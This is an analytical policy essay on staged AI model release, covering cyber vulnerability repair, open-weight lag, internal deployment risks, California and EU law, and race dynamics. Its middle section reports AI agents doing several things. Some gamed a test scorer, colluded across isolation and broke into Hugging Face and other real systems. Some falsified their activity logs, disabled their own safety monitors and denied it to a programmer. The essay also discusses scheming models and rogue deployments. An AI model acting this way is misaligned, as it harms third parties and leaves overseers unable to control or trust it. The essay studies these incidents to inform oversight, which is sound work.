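Repairing 60% of the flaws removes only about a third of the risk, because an attacker needs only one remaining flaw. When repairs are slow, the delay removes very little of the risk. Finding 20 flaws a week instead of 10 would not change any row of the table, because the users already find flaws faster than they can repair them.

In this example, the later weeks of the delay reduce risk the most. The first five weeks reduce the chance of a successful attack by about 11 percentage points, the next five by about 20, and the six after that by about 48. A rival model that arrives early therefore removes the most valuable weeks. In practice, the difference between early and later weeks may be smaller. If defenders first repair the most obvious flaws, which attackers would also have found first, the early weeks are worth more than they are here.

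### What companies did with Mythos Preview

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used public records of software flaws to compare 13 large American organisations that had the model under the restricted release with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from using it. Relative to the Chinese firms, the organisations with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws in their own products, an increase of about 36 per organisation each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws increased the most. Disclosures of flaws found by an organisation's own staff rose from an average of about 4 a month to 32.

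The extra work did not slow repairs of the flaws that outsiders reported through one large disclosure programme. Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

The size of the increase in disclosures depends on the comparison group. Measured against 26 large firms outside China, which are more like the American organisations, the increase was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. But Mosk had to end that comparison in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June, so it leaves out much of the increase, which came later.

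It is harder to tell whether the head start prevented any attacks. Of the flaws the organisations disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. The share exploited fell only because the organisations disclosed many more flaws. Mosk's data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. Many of the techniques attackers used that summer also predated the launch, so a reduction might take longer to appear. So far, companies have removed many weaknesses that attackers were not yet using, and publishing them has not caused an obvious wave of attacks.

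### Repairs to open-source software

Open-source projects have moved much more slowly. In May, Anthropic reported that it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws and that they had fixed 75 of them. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) shows how long the queue had become by 2 November, almost seven months after the launch. The dashboard's figures cover flaws of every severity and include those that other Claude models found.

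| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired 12% of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of the candidate flaws. Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an outside check, so some will be mistaken. The company says human review limits how quickly it can report flaws, so it has yet to tell maintainers about many real ones.

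Independent observers have questioned Anthropic's records. Security expert Schneier (2026), commenting on the May figures in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the data for the security company VulnCheck after nearly five months. The dashboard then counted 421 repaired flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 92% as serious and the maintainers 51%. The backlog of dangerous flaws is therefore probably much smaller than the number of candidates.

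Even so, the backlog of unrepaired flaws is large. The dashboard's count of repaired flaws rose by 208 in the roughly two months after Garrity's check. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to repair the rest of the flaws already reported to them, although some will turn out not to need repair.

Companies fix flaws faster than open-source projects mostly because of staffing. Anthropic says that customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and that they were faster largely because they were fixing their own code. Open-source volunteers have to read a stranger's report, decide whether it is right, and find time for the repair. Companies may have a hidden backlog too. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, while the increase Mosk measured comes to only about 470 disclosures a month across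 all 13 organisations. A banker told Evident's industry newsletter, *Much ado about Mythos*, that tests of the model had already produced about a year's worth of updates and repairs.

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) conclude that defenders will waste their head start unless someone also helps them sort the reports and distribute the repairs. I think this is right. Once flaws are easy to find, a developer can improve safety more by paying more people to check reports and write patches during the delay than by giving defenders another month of exclusive access.

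### When a patch is not enough

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can help attackers find the flaw because they can compare the old code with the new. *Open-weight models*, a page by the AI research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases. The fixes had been published but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

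Some patches also fail. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI models repair flaws in software that was not public, then tried other ways of attacking it. After a repair stopped the first attack, a different one succeeded in 92 of 524 tests, or about one in six. This rate is rough because the tests were not independent of one another. Still, a defender who assumes every patch works will overestimate how much a delay has achieved.

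### How long before attackers have something similar?

The head start shrinks when attackers get a comparable model without safeguards. The most likely source is an open-weight model.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model tested, matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the institute's longer simulated attacks. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but they got past this by asking again.

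In the most recent estimate, from October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of cyber ability. This estimate and the earlier one use different tests, so comparing them does not show that the lag grew over the summer.

Estimates for general ability vary more. Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers' training data includes some of the public questions, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

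For cyberattacks, it is reasonable to assume that delaying public release helps for about half a year. By October 2026, half a year after the launch of Mythos Preview, maintainers had repaired only a small fraction of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. Open models may take longer than usual to match Mythos Preview because it was such a large advance. In a US government test of writing working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, according to Mosk. AISI warns that its own figures do not predict whether open models will make a similar advance.

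The time it takes for a similar model to become available elsewhere limits how much safety a single developer can gain by waiting longer. If a similar model can be downloaded after six months, a twelve-month delay protects defenders about as much as a six-month delay, but the public waits twice as long.

### Dangers that nobody can patch

Delaying a model's public release works against hacking because defenders with early access can repair vulnerable software first. A hospital with early access to a model with expertise in dangerous pathogens cannot do the same, because nobody can change the features of the human body that a virus exploits.

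The nearest equivalent to a patch is better screening by DNA suppliers, who could use early access to look for dangerous orders that screening misses, much as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol. This helps only with suppliers that screen orders. Most other defences, such as vaccines and stocks of protective equipment, would take more than half a year to develop, make and distribute, and a vaccine usually has to target a particular disease.

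For biological weapons, a delay mainly postpones the danger. Suppose, purely for illustration, that public access to a model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year. A six-month delay avoids about half a percentage point of risk once, but the annual risk after release is still 1%. If defenders had been able to fix half of the weaknesses attackers could exploit during those six months, the risk would also have been lower in every later year.

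A delay is still worth something when the harm could be enormous. The developer can also use the time to improve its filters, which reduces the risk as long as the model stays on its servers. But once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, a better filter on the first one will not stop a determined attacker.

The harm from AI-generated sexual images of real people has already followed this course. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, keeping the model on its own servers and filtering the training data, the requests and the generated images. Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people.

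Four months later, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, and users could easily switch off its filter. People soon adapted it to produce sexual images of anyone whose photographs they could find. Reports of child sexual exploitation involving generative AI to the main American reporting centre rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Better detection may explain part of that increase, and the reports also cover other kinds of abuse. The four months before Stable Diffusion's release did little to protect the eventual victims, because they had no vulnerability they could have fixed in that time.

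### The case for releasing early

Delay has drawbacks, and most of them affect people outside the preview. One is that developers learn less about their own models. If a fault appears once in every million requests, a preview with 5,000 requests a day would take 200 days, on average, to produce one example. A public service with 100 million requests a day would produce about 100 examples on the first day.

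A restricted release also favours the organisations given access. The R Street Institute, a think tank that supports free markets, argues that tiered access leaves smaller defenders behind whether a company or a regulator chooses who gets access. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions on Mythos excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. Independent researchers, who find many of the flaws that companies later fix, had no access to Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so Hugging Face could use it without waiting for an invitation.

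Critics also doubt that attackers would gain much. Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, points out that AI tools have not produced a surge in successful attacks. He would have expected one by now if a shortage of unknown flaws had been holding attackers back. This is a serious argument, because a head start in repairing unknown flaws is worth less if most attackers get in by other means. But attackers did not have Mythos Preview, so we cannot infer from their record with weaker tools what they would have done with it.

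### What gradual access keeps

A developer can learn much of what a full release would show without opening the model to everyone at once. In the example above, opening the service to a random 1% of users would still produce a million requests a day, enough for the fault to appear about once a day. Only 1% as many people would be exposed to it. A random sample would also include people with ordinary and unusual needs who are left out when access goes only to a list of corporate partners.

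Choosing early users at random works better against accidental faults than against misuse. A random 1% of the public includes some criminals, and others could keep opening accounts until one was selected. Developers need to know who is using dangerous cyber abilities, so it makes sense to run two previews, one for a small share of the general public with those abilities blocked and another for identified defenders with them available. A few well-chosen outsiders can teach a developer a lot, as OpenAI found when academic partners tested GPT-2.

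In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue on economic grounds that a regulator should first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release the model or withdraw it. Regulators could instead tax developers for the harm their models are likely to cause, but developers and regulators disagree about the risks, and regulators cannot see what developers really expect.

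The benefits of a preview also reach people outside it. A small hospital can receive a patch that Microsoft wrote with Mythos Preview without having access to the model itself. According to Mosk, independent researchers who had searched only the selected organisations' code later reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Defenders without access to the preview could still use weaker public models, which had already helped Anthropic's customers make thousands of repairs.

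This only partly answers the complaint about favouritism. Firms in China and Russia could not join at any stage, although people all over the world use their products. A small organisation that writes its own software doesn't get much help from patches to someone else's. Developers could reduce the unfairness by reserving places for open-source maintainers and independent researchers, and letting new groups in every few weeks.

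Developers could also publish how many flaws defenders are repairing each week. If repairs are going quickly and no comparable open-weight model exists, another month of restricted access may prevent real harm. If repairs have stalled because maintainers are overwhelmed, the developer should pay for more help or move to the next stage, because waiting longer will not get the patches written.

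## Does keeping a model inside the laboratory contain the danger?

A developer's own staff and software use a model while it is withheld from the public. A rule that applies only at public release therefore does not cover what the model can do during training, testing and internal use. Making the rule stricter does not help, because harm can occur before release and some models are never released. Kwon and Casper find that most current regulation requires little disclosure about internal use, and that most duties start when a model is released outside the company.

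This objection matters more for models that cause harm on their own than for misuse by strangers. An agent can break into someone's computer without having any customers, as long as it can connect to that computer, and several agents did this in 2026.

### What went wrong in 2026

| Incident | When | Known harm | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into real systems during cyber tests | From April | Three organisations compromised | Anthropic began telling them on 27 July |
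| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June | Access to public and non-public files | September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | Intrusion into another company's systems | 21 July |
| OpenAI agents weaken the company's monitoring | 3 and 6 October | Internal safety alerts and a monitor switched off | 20 October |

On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the later attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to agents that got stuck on these tasks and looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages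 and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task.

The attack was unnecessary even as a way of cheating. The agents had worked out a general way to produce the answers within hours, but did not use it because they assumed the scorer would check how they got the answers. METR believes OpenAI never built that check. The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own activity records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. This is worrying for anyone who plans to rely on such records after a future incident.

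GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, reached general release on 9 July, after the government's tests and two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But no release rule would have applied to the model that primarily drove the incident, which was an internal research prototype "not intended for release", according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

The incident did little damage, but Amodei argues that a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast calls for some caution because he is a competitor who was arguing for slower development, although he applied the same warning to his own company. OpenAI slowed its frontier development in response to the incident, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*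 (2026).

METR had warned of this danger in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that they could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make them hard to shut down. METR expected the risk to get substantially worse within months.

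In Australia, the main complaint was about the delay. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Portal in June and opened public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The agent may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

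The government did not learn of the breach until September, which Albanese said was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government may have caused some of the delay itself, because *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) examined emails and texts and found delays in Canberra too. But officials could not start looking for further damage until somebody told them about the breach.

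Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 past test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected.

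The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems belonged to a real company but continued, obtaining credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was still in a simulation. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

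Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That is fair for a model that acted on false instructions, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising its mistake. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic rightly warns that three uncontrolled cases are too few to establish a trend. The earliest incident happened in April, and the evidence stayed for about three months in logs that nobody had checked closely enough. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

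OpenAI's October incidents happened during ordinary work. On 3 October a GPT-6.1 Sol agent that was repairing a testing system, and had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts. Three days later a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off, and had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026)). But Astra had been on general release for a month by then, and its release safeguards applied to customers' use of it and did not cover the actions of OpenAI's own agents.

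### Tests can cause the harm they are meant to prevent

The Hugging Face attack and all three of Anthropic's incidents took place during tests of hacking ability. A staged policy calls for more of these tests, often with the safeguards off, so a longer laboratory stage could lead to more accidents if the test environments are not fully isolated.

These incidents are not a reason for developers to release models sooner. Releasing GPT-5.6 Sol a month earlier would not have made OpenAI's test environment any better isolated. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did, which is a reason to have some protection in place from the first internal run. Even when testers have to remove the filters, they can check beforehand that the test machines cannot reach the internet, and monitor the runs as they happen. Anthropic admits that these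 precautions could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

### Theft of an unreleased model

*AI Behind Closed Doors* lists foreign governments, terrorist groups and rival companies among those who might steal a developer's most advanced model. It also discusses how a rogue employee could misuse an internal model or tamper with the training of its successors.

Even a closely held model can leak in less drastic ways. In April, Anthropic began investigating a report that outsiders had reached Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* cites a Bloomberg report that the users belonged to a small private online forum. They had used the model rather than stolen its weights, so Anthropic could cut them off. But Anthropic had withheld the model because hackers could find it so useful, and one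 weak point at a contractor was enough to give outsiders access.

A longer laboratory stage gives thieves more time. For illustration, a 1% monthly chance of theft would add up to about 6% over six months and 11% over a year. The risk continues after release, because the weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's servers. But a copy stolen in the model's first weeks is more valuable, because it gives the thief abilities that nobody outside has prepared for, and defenders lose their head start. Developers therefore need their strongest security as soon as a model becomes dangerous, which may be before training has finished.

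### Using unreleased models to build stronger ones

*AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that a model able to do AI researchers' jobs might be worth more inside the company that built it than as a product. Those researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, and such a model could turn a staff of hundreds into the equivalent of tens of millions. The company with the best model would then improve fastest and pull further ahead. It would also have less reason to sell access to its best work or tell competitors about it.

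The danger is that the company may rely on a model whose faults it has not found. Suppose the model pursues harmful goals and hides them, which researchers call scheming. It might write much of the code for its successor, choose the training data and review other agents' work. People would struggle to check all of this as fast as agents produce it, and the successor could inherit the fault.

The report, published in April 2025, had no public evidence of what internal systems were allowed to do and described the possible permissions as hypothetical. OpenAI's October disclosure provided some of that evidence by showing that at least two of the company's agents could change the systems that monitored them. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had been drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In July, more than 1,300 employees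 of frontier companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to IFP, an American think tank. They argued that the companies were close to fully automating it.

This danger comes from the same internal research that supporters of staged release count on to protect a developer's lead. A strict release rule could make the danger worse, because computing power that would have served customers becomes available for training the next model.

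### Is the gap between the company and the public widening?

Outsiders cannot prepare for a model's abilities if they do not know about them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a company could gather a great deal of economic and political power through internal models before governments noticed. Published test scores give only a partial warning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so that evidence has to come from inside the companies.

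The gap between internal and public models has not clearly widened in calendar time. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months before releasing it in 2023. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites METR's estimate from early 2026 that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. These figures compare one model with an average across companies, so they do not establish that the gap has shrunk. If progress has sped up as much as Amodei says, two months now brings more new ability than it used to.

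A staged policy would deliberately widen the gap, as Anthropic's pause on general releases already does. The public can judge such a pause only if the company keeps reporting on models it has not released, as Anthropic's Risk Reports do for some of them. METR's assessment of the four companies was useful for the same reason, but the pilot's terms let any company drop out silently before publication, so one with alarming results could have left without readers knowing it had taken part.

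### California's duty to report on internal use

Three remedies apply before release: California's reporting duties, the EU's AI Act and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one. They show mixed results when tested against the incidents.

| Incident | SB 53 | EU AI Act, if it covers internal tests | Waiting period before AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber tests | Little, until Anthropic found the incidents | A duty to assess the risk beforehand | None |
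| Medicare portal | Probably nothing | Perhaps a report to Brussels, but not to Canberra | Probably none |
| Hugging Face | Perhaps a report to the state | A duty to assess the risk beforehand | None |
| Weakened monitoring | Perhaps a report to the state | Perhaps a report to Brussels | Might have kept Astra off the work, if the wait were long enough |

The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These rules improve on a law that starts at release because they apply to models that the company never sells.

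The incidents mostly fell short of what SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The breach of a Medicare statistics portal was far below the law's casualty and damage thresholds, so OpenAI could probably have waited three months to disclose it without breaking the law. The Astra agent that removed its monitor and denied doing so comes closest, but such deception counts under SB 53 only if it materially increases catastrophic risk, and the company makes that judgement first. The same condition applies to the falsified records in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI disclosed that attack ten days after it began, so the law's 15-day limit would not have led to earlier disclosure.

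A reporting deadline also starts only when a company discovers the problem. Anthropic could not have reported its April incident that month because it did not yet know about it. SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim, so a confidential report to an office in California would not have helped Australia.

### Does Europe's research exemption cover these tests?

The EU's AI Act could reach further, because the Commission can demand changes as well as reports, but it is uncertain whether the Act applies inside a laboratory. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development".

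Pistillo sets out the arguments on each side and concludes that the exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) are both narrow. A company can put a system into service for its own use, so Article 2(8) may stop applying when internal use begins, well before release. The word "sole" in Article 2(6) seems to rule out a model that also has a commercial purpose. The act's preamble separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and Pistillo explains the difference using EU chemicals law, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions, usually on a laboratory scale, while product research aims to develop or improve something for sale. Training a deliberately flawed model to study deception would count as scientific research, but improving the training process for the next commercial model would not.

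There are good arguments on the other side. The preamble also says that a developer's duties should not apply to a model it uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. The analogy with chemicals may also be poor, since some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is done on an enormous scale. Pistillo treats the question as open.

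OpenAI could most easily claim the exemption for the prototype that drove the Hugging Face attack, because the company never meant to release that prototype. The claim is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on general release when the attack began. If the exemption depends on controlled conditions, it is also hard to apply to agents that had broken into another company.

The Commission may soon have to take a position. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents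 could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the act covers internal research. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the replies.

If the act does apply, it already applied in July and did not prevent the incidents. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks had been in force for almost a year, and both companies had signed the code of practice. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August, so the threat of a fine may make companies more careful from now on. If the exemption covers these tests, however, EU law will do little to constrain a model when its safeguards are most likely to be off.

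### A wait before the next model

In his outline for legislation, Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a shorter version and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

This would give testers and embedded evaluators time to find faults before a model could pass them on. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident or Anthropic's incidents, because those agents were being tested, which the wait is meant to allow. It might have affected one of the October incidents. OpenAI was using Astra by 2 August at the latest, 65 days before an Astra agent removed its monitor. A 60-day wait starting on that date would have expired five days before the incident, but a 90-day wait would have kept Astra off the task if the task counted as AI research.

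Two weeks looks short compared with the time it took to understand these problems. METR and its partner needed three visits over 18 days to study roughly one week of agent activity. Anthropic took about three months to notice its first incident. The 14-day wait is still longer than many outside testers get, and it can help Anthropic learn the drawbacks of a longer one.

A legal version would need careful definitions, because a company could describe capability research as safety research, much as it might describe product research as science to stay outside the AI Act. It could also release a series of small upgrades, none "much stronger" than the last. Regulators could deal with the upgrades by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait.

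### Starting the stages earlier

The simplest change would be to start staged access inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends testing a model for scheming before employees start using it, deciding which staff may use it and for what, and having a separate internal board supervise those decisions. It also recommends telling selected officials about a model's abilities and safeguards before internal use starts. Its review of other industries offers precedents, because rules on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides already restrict what happens before a product reaches the market.

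The most useful restriction in OpenAI's October incidents would have been to stop agents from changing their own monitoring without a person's approval. This would slow some work, and OpenAI would have to decide which changes need approval. But every other internal check is less reliable if an agent can switch off its monitor.

Companies also need to learn from failures that cause little damage. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log them and have independent investigators look for the causes of the worst ones. Legislators could also require developers to tell anyone whose systems an agent has entered within a fixed number of days of finding out. The rule would apply without anyone having to prove a catastrophic risk or decide whether the agent was doing research, so the victim could start repairs before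 any legal dispute was settled.

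## Does staged release cost a company or a country its lead?

Longer tests, limited previews and waiting periods all take time, and a competitor that skips them may get ahead. How much this matters depends on who is competing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another for customers and staff. Smaller developers compete with all three on much tighter budgets. The United States competes with China, whose companies do not need Washington's permission to release a model. If every large American company had to wait 30 days before each release, Anthropic and OpenAI would stay roughly level, while Chinese companies would gain a month on both in the public market.

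### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *μ*. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

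A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, teams differ so much in capability that skipping precautions gains them little, so skill mostly decides the race.

Suppose *n* teams all choose the same safety level *s*, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than losing to a rival, so its expected gain is *seε*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens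 at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1.

The table applies the formulas to a race with *μ* = 2 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

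Enmity makes the race more dangerous, and so do extra teams in most cases. A team in a crowded race probably won't win, so it has less to lose by being reckless. But extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With *μ* = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

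When every team in the model knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. If it leads by 0.1 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Teams that do not know how close their rivals are cannot match their safety level to their lead in this way. Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were in roughly that position in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now know much more about one another, partly because independent testers rank their models within days of release.

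The race model is a weak argument against the disclosure rules in California and Europe. Its teams learn about one another's capabilities, but they cannot make a safety agreement and check that others are keeping it. Information about safeguards could make such an agreement possible. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

In 2026 the best public model has changed several times, and the companies that fell behind have kept selling theirs, whereas the race model assumes a single race with one winner. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. That is roughly true of halting training but much less true of delaying a release, because the company can keep working on its next model.

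Some precautions may even help a company compete, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is "very real", and that Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, though being ahead also speeds up the field. His evidence is mostly his own experience running the company, so it makes the effect plausible but doesn't show that it is as strong as the pressure to cut corners.

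### What a month is worth

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one score, which can be used to estimate roughly how much a delay matters. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Globaia explains that only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

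A 30-day delay is therefore worth 14 × 30/365, or about 1.2 points.

| Delay | Average progress in that time |
|---|---|
| 13 days, the length of the GPT-5.6 preview | 0.5 points |
| 30 days | 1.2 points |
| 6 weeks, Anthropic's training delay | 1.6 points |
| 90 days | 3.5 points |

These differences are small, but the leading companies are close together. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that by 23 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had caught up with Fable 5.1, and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. A company that waited 90 days could easily have dropped from first to third.

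Claude Fable 5.2 shows how quickly a lead can disappear. Anthropic released it on 9 November, and Epoch's November newsletter put its index score at 174, five points above the previous record and equal to more than four months of progress at the average rate. Eight days later, on 17 November, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) names them as the top two models on the index.

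If a regulator had delayed only Fable 5.2 by 30 days, the model would have come out on 9 December. Anthropic would have lost its eight-day lead, and OpenAI would have had the best public model for about three weeks. If the regulator had delayed both companies' models by 30 days, Anthropic would still have launched first and OpenAI would still have caught up about a week later. The public would have waited an extra month for both models, but neither company would have gained an advantage over the other.

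Progress comes in jumps, so the average rate is a poor guide to what one company loses by waiting. A company that delays a release by a month may lose nothing if no rival launches in that time, or its whole lead if one does.

The index is also too imprecise to measure a delay of a few weeks. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's comparison but 169 by the time Fable 5.2 beat it, presumably because Epoch recalculates older scores as it adds models and benchmarks. That three-point change is larger than the effect of a 30-day delay. An overall score also leaves out differences that matter to customers. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering, so a company can lose first place overall and still have the best product for programmers.

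### Delaying a release or delaying research

A company that withholds a model can still use it to build the next one, so delaying release does not necessarily slow its research.

| | One company waits | All of them wait |
|---|---|---|
| Only release waits | The company loses sales and may drop in public rankings, but its next model need not be late | The companies keep their order, and customers get each model later |
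| Research waits too | The company falls behind in the laboratory as well as in the market | The companies keep their order, and everyone develops stronger models later |

The lag caused by a fixed release delay does not build up. If a company releases every model 30 days late, the models its customers use are always about 1.2 points behind those they would otherwise have had, whether it has released two models under the rule or ten. Delays in research can build up, because researchers use each model to help develop its successor.

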